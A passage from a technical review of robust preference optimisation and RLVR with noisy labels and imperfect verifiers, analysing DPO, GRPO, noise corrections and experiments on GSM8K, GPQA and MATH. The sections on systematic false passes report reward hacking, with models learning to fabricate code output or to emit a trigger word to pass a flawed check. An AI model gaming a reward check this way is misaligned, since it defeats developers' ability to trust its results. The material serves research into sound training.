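Five of the six results clearly favour the robust policy, but the choice of judge affects the results as much as the radius does. The comparison with NashMD does not isolate the effect of the ambiguity set, because the robust version also trained a separate rival, while NashMD's rival was a mixture of the current and reference models. Changing the judge tests whether a policy still performs well under different preferences. None of the three experiments flipped training labels, so they do not show how the method handles incorrect labels.

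## How robustness is measured on reasoning tasks

Most tests of robust training measure the quality of chat or summaries, which requires a judge. Reasoning tasks need no judge, because a program can check answers to mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions, both to label the training pairs and to score the trained model. This should make them good tests of robustness, but the main studies that report reasoning scores for a robust method either used the original labels or added noise to general chat data.

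### Pairs from checked answers

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, gave an early recipe for building preference pairs from checked answers. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, now long obsolete, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, with reasoning and a final answer.
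2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and sorts the solutions into right and wrong.
3. The program forms ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the preferred answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer.
4. The model trains on these pairs, then serves as the starting point and reference model for the next round.

Some problems were too hard for the model to solve even once, so the researchers added the dataset's own written solution to the right ones. The loss for a pair is

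$$-\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\frac{c}{|y_w|}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

where |y_w| is the length of the right solution and c was 1. The first term is DPO. The second trains the model to imitate the right solution, and it made a large difference. In the first round, plain DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 61.8%, while the full loss raised it to 73.1%. Plain DPO had widened the gap between right and wrong solutions while lowering the probability of both.

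Accuracy rose to 78.0% in the second round, 81.1% in the third and 81.6% in the fourth. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model and sampling again.

Later work has kept the method but changed how it selects pairs. *HS-STaR* (2025) uses each solution at most once, so a problem with three right solutions and 27 wrong ones gives three pairs. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) adds pairs that teach a model to check solutions as well as write them. For legal questions, *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger model write a deliberately flawed answer and then correct it. Many developers have since dropped the pairs and use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, as *G3PO* (2026) describes.

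### One wrong key spoils every pair for its problem

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the correct answer is the total, 72. Suppose the answer key wrongly lists 70. Of the model's 30 solutions, 18 reach 72, four reach 70 and eight reach something else. The program marks the four solutions that reach 70 as right and the other 26 as wrong. In about seven of the ten pairs, the label therefore ranks an incorrect solution above a correct one, and the remaining pairs compare two incorrect solutions.

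If each of a problem's ten labels flips independently with probability 1%, the chance that more than half of them flip is about two in ten billion. If instead 1% of the answer keys are wrong, more than half of the labels can flip on 75 of the 7,500 problems.

Most of the bounds in earlier sections assume independent pairs. Pang and colleagues trained on up to 60,000 pairs per round, but those pairs shared 7,500 answer keys. For errors in the keys, the effective sample size is closer to 7,500, so a term proportional to 1/√N is about 2.8 times larger. If 1% of the keys were wrong, correcting for an average flip rate of 1%, as rDPO does, would barely change what the model learns about the 75 affected problems.

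Further rounds don't help, because every round uses the same answer key. The imitation term also keeps training the model toward the preferred solution after the DPO term has weakened. With β = 0.1, the size of DPO's gradient on the preferred solution's log-probability falls from 0.05 at a margin of zero to about 0.005 at a margin of 3. For a 200-token solution, the imitation term adds 0.005 at every margin.

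However, grouped errors are easier to detect than scattered ones. When 18 of 30 solutions agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, a person should check the key. This method works only if the model usually solves the problem.

A correct answer key can also produce bad pairs, because the program checks only the final answer. On a four-option question that the model can only guess, seven or eight of the 30 solutions will be right by luck, with reasoning no better than that in the others. Pang and colleagues raised this concern about ARC, a set of school science questions, but still improved accuracy on its harder part from 77.8% to 86.7%. They had no cleaner labels to compare with, so the effect of the lucky guesses on accuracy is unknown.

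Some ways of selecting pairs would increase the proportion of wrong labels. Li and colleagues keep only the pairs where the student model rates the flawed answer well above the corrected one, which ROPO would tend to discard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the student's ratings contradict 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. Their filter would keep 40 wrong labels and 190 correct ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 17%.

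### Reversed labels that still help

Wrong labels may barely affect final accuracy. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, one for each combination of a right or wrong preferred solution with a right or wrong rejected one. It then used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on each set.

Training on any of the four sets raised the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The set that preferred right solutions to wrong ones worked best, and the set that paired two wrong solutions worked worst. The reversed set, which always preferred a wrong solution to a right one, fell in between. On science and engineering questions, the model scored 56.6% after training on the reversed set and 57.3% after training on the correct labels.

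Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That could explain why pairs of two right solutions help, but it doesn't easily explain why reversed pairs do, since wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. The model may have learned something that all four sets share, such as the format of the solutions. Part of the gain could also be chance, because the average includes two AIME competitions with only 30 questions each.

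In this experiment, reversing every label lowered the score by at most 1.1 points compared with correct labels. If the harm is proportional to the share of wrong labels, flipping 20% would lower it by about 0.2 points. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of questions, detecting a 0.2-point gap at two standard errors would take about 100,000 questions. An ordinary benchmark is too small for that, so any method, including plain DPO, would look robust here.

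The choice of benchmark can determine whether a method appears to help or hurt. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), DPO on randomly chosen pairs lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 0.8 to 1.1 points but slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K.

### DPO-COV's reasoning scores

Chen and colleagues tested DPO-COV, which combines estimated label shifts with pessimism and a length penalty, on five sets of reasoning questions. The last two rows of the table were calculated for this report.

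| Accuracy | GSM8K | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | GPQA Main | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPO-COV | 46.78% | 72.52% | 49.32% | 29.91% | 31.31% |
| Corruption only | 46.25% | 72.14% | 47.35% | 27.68% | 29.29% |
| Pessimism only | 45.19% | 72.14% | 46.16% | 23.88% | 28.39% |
| Length penalty only | 44.50% | 72.31% | 46.16% | 25.22% | 29.29% |
| DPO | 45.26% | 71.89% | 46.50% | 26.12% | 34.85% |
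| Before preference training | 42.38% | 71.72% | 45.14% | 28.35% | 26.26% |
| Standard error of one score (points) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| DPO-COV's lead over DPO (questions) | 20 | 15 | 33 | 17 | −7 |

GSM8K problems require several steps of arithmetic and a numerical answer. ARC tests school science with multiple-choice questions, and its Challenge set contains the harder ones. GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators selected the Diamond subset for quality and difficulty.

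These scores apparently come from models trained on the original labels, because Chen and colleagues refer to the settings of that run and report only chat win rates for the models trained with 25% of labels changed. The table therefore shows how each method affects reasoning after training on general chat pairs without added noise.

DPO-COV has the highest score in four of the five columns, but plain DPO leads on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points. That set has 198 questions, so the standard error of DPO-COV's score is

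$$\sqrt{\frac{0.313\times 0.687}{198}}\approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 25% to 38%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is 4.7 points, so DPO's lead of seven questions is well within chance. A gap of this size would need about 1,400 questions to reach two standard errors. None of DPO-COV's leads over DPO in the other columns exceeds 1.4 standard errors on the same calculation.

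As with the chat scores, this calculation is too cautious because the models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation in difficulty that they share. The standard error then depends on how many questions only one model gets right. DPO-COV's lead on ARC Challenge reaches two standard errors if fewer than about 270 of the 1,172 questions are like this. That is plausible for two lightly trained versions of the same model, so the lead may be real. On GPQA Diamond, the number would have to be 12 or fewer.

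The GPQA scores are also hard to interpret because guessing gives 25%, and most of the scores on the main set are close to that. The model before preference training beat every trained version except full DPO-COV. The main set includes the 198 Diamond questions, so the last two columns overlap. If DPO's model gave the same answers in both tests, it got only 48 of the other 250 questions right, or 19%. The pessimistic version's 28.39% on Diamond must be a misprint, since no whole number of right answers out of 198 gives that percentage.

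### Noise on chat, scores on mathematics

*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) tested its method on noisy labels and on mathematics, but not on the two together. When Ji and Wan flipped 20% of the training labels, TLRS-DPO lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and DPO lost 8.7. They give no GSM8K score for a model trained on flipped labels.

On GSM8K without added noise, TLRS-DPO scored 67.5% and DPO 58.3%, averaged over three runs. The 9.2-point gap is far larger than the sampling error. On what Ji and Wan call a representative subset of GSM8K, TLRS-DPO scored 80.7% and DPO 72.4%. DPO did 14 points better on that subset than on the full benchmark, so the subset must be easier or the setup must have differed.

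TLRS-DPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty lowers the probability of tokens in the rejected answer whose probability has risen unusually far above the reference model's. If the label is correct, the penalty can target a specific error, such as a wrong number in a calculation. But if the label is flipped, the rejected answer is the better one, so the penalty falls on the tokens that the model has most clearly learned to favour. Ji and Wan argue that focusing on a few tokens limits the damage from noise, but they don't address this case.

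In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on reasoning after corrupting the training labels. They trained the models on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rate each comparison on a seven-level scale from much worse to much better. Their method learns the boundaries between these levels on the reward scale. They corrupted the ratings with either "shift" noise, which moves a rating one level up or down, or "random" noise, which replaces it with any of the seven levels. The table shows how often the reward model then preferred the better of two answers in the reasoning parts of two benchmarks.

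| Share of ratings corrupted | RewardBench, reasoning | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Shift, 25% | 77.1% | 57.5% | 51.8% |
| Shift, 50% | 76.4% | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Shift, 75% | 72.6% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| Shift, 100% | 88.1% | 55.6% | 52.7% |
| Random, 25% | 72.2% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| Random, 50% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 50.0% |
| Random, 75% | 72.4% | 53.1% | 48.9% |
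| Random, 100% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 49.8% |

Shift noise is mild even at 100% because it reverses no preferences. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but never into "slightly worse". Random noise does reverse preferences, but a smaller share than the share of ratings it replaces. Three of the seven rating levels favour the wrong answer, so replacing 25% of ratings reverses about 11% of the clear preferences and turns another 4% into ties.

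The RewardBench scores do not fall steadily as noise increases. The highest score came from ratings that had all been shifted, and purely random ratings gave a higher score than ratings of which half had been replaced. A reward model that has learned nothing can still score far from 50% if the right and wrong solutions differ in length or style and it happens to favour one kind. On RM-Bench, the scores were close to 50% even without noise, so there was little above-chance accuracy for noise to reduce.

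Afsharrad and colleagues tested only their own method under noise, so the results do not show whether it is more robust than an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. They also did not train a policy with these reward models. A reward model that ranks two given solutions correctly may still work poorly for training a policy to produce high-scoring solutions.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test would put the errors in the reasoning data. In one version of the data, pairs would be flipped independently. In another, some answer keys would be replaced with plausible wrong answers before the pairs are formed. If both versions had the same share of wrong pairs, comparing them would show whether a method that handles scattered errors also handles grouped ones. In a third version, right answers written in an unexpected form could be rejected, which is a common fault of automatic checkers.

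Measuring robustness requires several noise rates, including zero. Luo and colleagues compared their method, RW-DPO, with DPO trained on unflipped labels. RW-DPO's win rate was 53.4% with 10% of its training labels flipped, 53.7% with 20% and 55.1% with 30%. Extra wrong labels should not make a method better, so part of this lead must be chance or a benefit unrelated to noise. Testing each method at zero noise helps separate that benefit from robustness. Every method should also train on the same corrupted pairs, as in Cho and colleagues' chat experiments on PLC-DPO.

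The test also has to show that wrong labels do harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a measuring procedure with two checks. One compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and the other uses a change with a known effect. For robust training, the second check would be to train a model with plain DPO on heavily corrupted labels. If its accuracy hardly falls, as in the experiment with reversed pairs, the setup cannot be used to distinguish a robust method from an ordinary one.

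The DPO baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, with the same number of trials for β, the learning rate and the length of training. DPO should also be tested with the imitation term added, which raised GSM8K accuracy by 11 points in the first round of Pang and colleagues' experiment. DPO-COV's pessimism is a weak form of this term. A robust method that includes it could beat plain DPO for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

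Each repeated training run should use a new random seed and a new draw of the corrupted labels. Xu and colleagues average five runs, but the runs differ only in which 1,000 test pairs they sample, so the average does not show how much scores vary between training runs. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per method give a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference between two methods. A lead of less than about 1.6 points would be inconclusive, even with unlimited test questions.

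Finally, the benchmark needs enough questions, and scores on it must have room to rise and fall. Leading models now answer almost all of GSM8K and ARC correctly, and more than 90% of GPQA Diamond. Researchers can still use these sets to compare methods on a weak model, but can learn little from them about how a current one would respond to bad labels. Scores near 100% also need different error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. At DPO-COV's 31% on GPQA Diamond, the formula is accurate to within half a point. For a model with 192 of the 198 questions right, it gives an interval of 94.6% to 99.4%, while the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, is 93.5% to 98.6%.

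## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning

The automatic checks that supply the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes. Programs that compare mathematical answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Software tests and AI judges more often accept wrong answers.

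### How GRPO learns from a check

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of solutions to a problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The check gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage.
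4. The update raises the probability of solutions with positive advantages and lowers that of the others.

If two of eight solutions pass, each passing solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Most versions also clip the update to limit how far one step can change a token's probability, and many add a KL penalty.

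A check can give a wrong solution a reward of 1 (a false pass) or a correct one a reward of 0 (a false fail). These errors change the score of a single solution, whereas a flipped preference reverses a comparison between two. Suppose one of eight solutions is correct. If the check wrongly fails it, all eight score zero and the update does nothing. If the check wrongly passes one of the other seven, the model learns equally from a correct solution and a wrong one. The check can rank a wrong solution above the correct one only if it makes both errors in the same group.

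### Errors scale the learning signal

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that the check fails a correct solution with probability ρ⁻ and passes a wrong one with probability ρ⁺, whatever the solution contains. A correct solution then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. Subtracting the group average leaves only the difference between them,

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

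If 10% of wrong solutions pass and 20% of correct ones fail, correct solutions earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. If both error rates equal ε, the difference shrinks to 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped preference labels.

The correction resembles rDPO's. It replaces each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J, so in the example a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. The corrected rewards average 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

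In ordinary GRPO, this changes nothing. Subtracting the average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J, which leaves the same advantages as before. Errors also distort the standard deviation. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a share μ = ρ⁺ + Jp of its solutions pass, and the errors multiply the expected gradient by

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

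In the example, this factor is 0.56 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, 0.70 at 50% and 0.47 at 90%. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that the errors add, and divide by the square root of the rest. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so it needs only the first correction.

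The main experiments used Dr. GRPO and took rewards from reward models with estimated error rates. The tasks were word problems from GSM8K and programming problems from APPS.

| Reward model and task | False passes | False fails | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 22% | 32% | 72.6% → 74.9% | 64.0% → 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2% | 39% | 70.9% → 73.2% | 52.5% → 59.2% |
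| RM-Mistral-7B, APPS | 53% | 23% | 9.0% → 10.5% | 8.6% → 8.7% |

The correction helped in all six cases, by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. But with a single pair of error rates for all problems, it only multiplies every advantage in Dr. GRPO by 1/J. An Adam-family optimiser largely cancels such scaling, so the main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Lowering the penalty instead might have given much of the same gain. In a test with artificial errors at the example's rates, Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.8% without the correction, 71.0% with it and 65.7% with perfect rewards. Since the corrected run beat the one with perfect rewards, removing errors can't by itself explain the result.

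By El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should have no effect compared with ordinary GRPO. Yet it changed Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They take this as evidence that the method needs both corrections, but the differences must be due to chance. The larger one, 3.7 points, exceeds the gains from the full correction in the same test, which were 2.7 and 2.8 points.

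The error rates may also be inaccurate. The researchers estimated false passes by altering numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to correct programs, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these.

### When noise only slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors change where training ends or only how long it takes. In the simplest version of their model, b is the probability of a wrong solution to one problem, η is the learning rate and μ is again the share of solutions that pass. Without a KL penalty, b changes at the rate

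$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}\;b^2(1-b)^2.$$

Only the sign of J determines whether b tends to fall or rise. If J is positive, b falls towards zero, however noisy the check, though at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps as with an error-free check. If J is zero, b does not change systematically, and if J is negative, wrong solutions take over. Whatever the value of J, a problem the model never solves stays unsolved.

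Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty, and averaged the results over five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False passes | False fails | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
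| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction near J = 0 matches the prediction. But training lasted only two epochs, so the experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

At J = 0.3, false passes did more harm than false fails. Rad and colleagues link this to the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas predict the opposite, that learning at that stage converges faster without false fails. The equation above explains the result better. It predicts that, on a problem the model solves 13% of the time, learning is 2.3 times as fast with only false fails as with only false passes, because the few solutions that pass when there are only false fails are all correct.

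### When noise changes the endpoint

With a KL penalty, noise can also lower the endpoint, because a weaker reward signal does less to offset the penalty. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, the final success probability p satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}},$$

where p_ref is the initial success probability and β the strength of the penalty. With p_ref = 30% and the example's error rates, training ends at 64% for β = 1 and 91% for β = 0.5, while perfect rewards would take both close to 100%. At β = 0.1, the noisy endpoint is also above 99.99%, so in this model noise lowers the endpoint noticeably only if the penalty is strong.

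Both analyses assume that a solution's content does not affect the chance of an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, broke this assumption on arithmetic problems by making the check pass any solution that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write code and invent its output.

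Collapse can follow even if false passes are rare at first. In that case, J starts high but falls as the model learns to produce the word. Systematic false fails are usually less dangerous because the model can learn to avoid them. For example, one model avoided a check that rejected correct answers in English by answering in Chinese.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the data available during training are not, in general, enough to detect false passes. Their remedy uses separate audits of whether solutions are correct.

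### Gains from incorrect labels

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported gains that these models do not predict. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They labelled each training problem with the model's most common answer, kept only the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded solutions that matched it.

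| Reward | Change in MATH-500 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | +29.1 |
| Incorrect labels | +24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards have a J of zero. When the labels are truly incorrect, no correct solution can match them, so J is negative and accuracy should have fallen.

The gains seem to depend on what the model learned before this training. Llama and OLMo models gained little from incorrect or random rewards, or got worse. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the reward carries no information. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in Python without running the code. The starting model did this in 65% of its answers and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with incorrect or random rewards raised the share to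 90% or more. But if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, using Python in every answer would have added only 11.5 percentage points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newer problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

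### The same data, re-checked

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers matched the key in a different form. The researchers then re-checked the whole dataset:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers to each problem.
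2. A program compared each "incorrect" label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 labels and improved GPT-5's instructions until they found no errors.

This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time, so either the first sample had unusually many by chance or some correct labels remain. If any remain, the results below understate the harm.

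Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining labels, all supposedly wrong, than when trained on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two mathematics competitions. Rewarding only the answer's format worked at least as well as training on the wrong labels. The average gap across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. When the labels were random numbers, which are rarely plausible answers, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy.

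The dispute is therefore over whether training only on wrong labels lowers the MATH-500 score by 5 points or 9. Zhu and Kang's model still did at least as well as the starting model with one attempt per problem, but it solved fewer problems with several attempts.

The researchers also tested the effect of human annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions. Training on the corrected version gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher.

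### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Studies that report more tolerance use a different kind of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result in a group. This changes the sign of every advantage, so reversals with probability q multiply the expected advantage by 1 − 2q. At q = 20%, the average score was within a point of the score with correct rewards, though the 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.9 points lower to 1.8 higher. Reversals were redrawn each time training returned to a problem, so errors could average out.

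If the answer key is wrong for a problem, every correct solution to that problem fails, so the error does not average out. If 30% of the wrong solutions match the key, J is 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3 on that problem, even if it is close to 1 on every other problem. A correction based on average error rates cannot change the sign on the affected problems. Zhu and Kang tested one such correction with 50% wrong labels and gave it the true noise rate. Neither this correction nor four other GRPO variants improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

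### Replacing suspect labels during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, try to repair the labels instead. They call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces that answer. Every solution the model produces is then marked wrong, so the problem is wasted but teaches the model nothing false. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes gives that answer, which training then rewards.

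Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, because skills learned on the correctly labelled problems helped with the others. Yang and colleagues' Online Label Refinement (OLR) uses this improvement to correct labels. After about five epochs, it replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the model's solutions has been rising and it has been the most common answer in earlier epochs.

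They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8% before training.

| Share of wrong labels | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive labels, GRPO | 44.5% | 38.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Inactive labels, OLR | 44.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% | 38.9% | 37.4% |
| Active labels, GRPO | 38.2% | 37.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
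| Active labels, OLR | 44.0% | 38.7% | 41.9% | 37.2% | 25.1% |

OLR improved every result, by an average of 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. With active labels, it did better when 50% of the labels were wrong than when 30% were, so individual results may be off by several points. In the run with 50% active labels, more than 90% of the answers OLR chose were correct.

When half the labels were wrong, a method that ignored the labels and rewarded the most common answer scored 36.9%, slightly better than plain GRPO with either kind of wrong label. The active labels may also have been easier to overcome than a fixed error in an answer key, because the researchers drew them from the model's current wrong answers during training, so a problem's wrong label could change each time the problem came up.

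### What this means for preference pairs

None of these experiments trained on preference pairs built from the same checks, but we can calculate how often a check would order two solutions correctly. If one solution is correct, the other is wrong, and errors are independent at the example's rates, the check orders them correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and reverses them with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Otherwise, both get the same reward and form no pair. The difference between the two probabilities is 70%, which equals J.

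Only 2.7% of the labels on such pairs are therefore reversed, far below either error rate. Pairs in which neither solution is better are a bigger problem. If the model solves a problem half the time, such ties make up 25% of the pairs. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, 52% of the pairs compare two wrong solutions. rDPO corrects only for reversals, so a method with a category for ties, such as PLC-DPO, fits these errors better.

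Random errors probably do more lasting harm in a fixed set of preference pairs than in GRPO, because a fixed dataset repeats the same errors in every epoch, while GRPO samples new solutions, with new reward errors, each time it returns to a problem. DPO also gives a pair more weight when the model disagrees with its label.

For wrong answer keys, Zhu and Kang's results favour re-checking the data over correcting the loss. An inactive wrong key should be harmless, since no solution passes and the problem yields no pairs. But Pang and colleagues' recipe adds the dataset's own solution when none of the model's solutions pass. If that solution is also wrong, the error becomes active. When training runs for several rounds, developers could also use OLR's test: record the model's most common answer in each round, and re-check the key if an answer that differs from it keeps becoming more common.

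Systematic false passes are harder to catch. If a certain word always makes a solution pass the check, the word never appears in a rejected answer. DPO then trains the model to favour the word with every pair that contains it, and each new round produces more such pairs. To find the word, a developer would have to audit solutions that passed.
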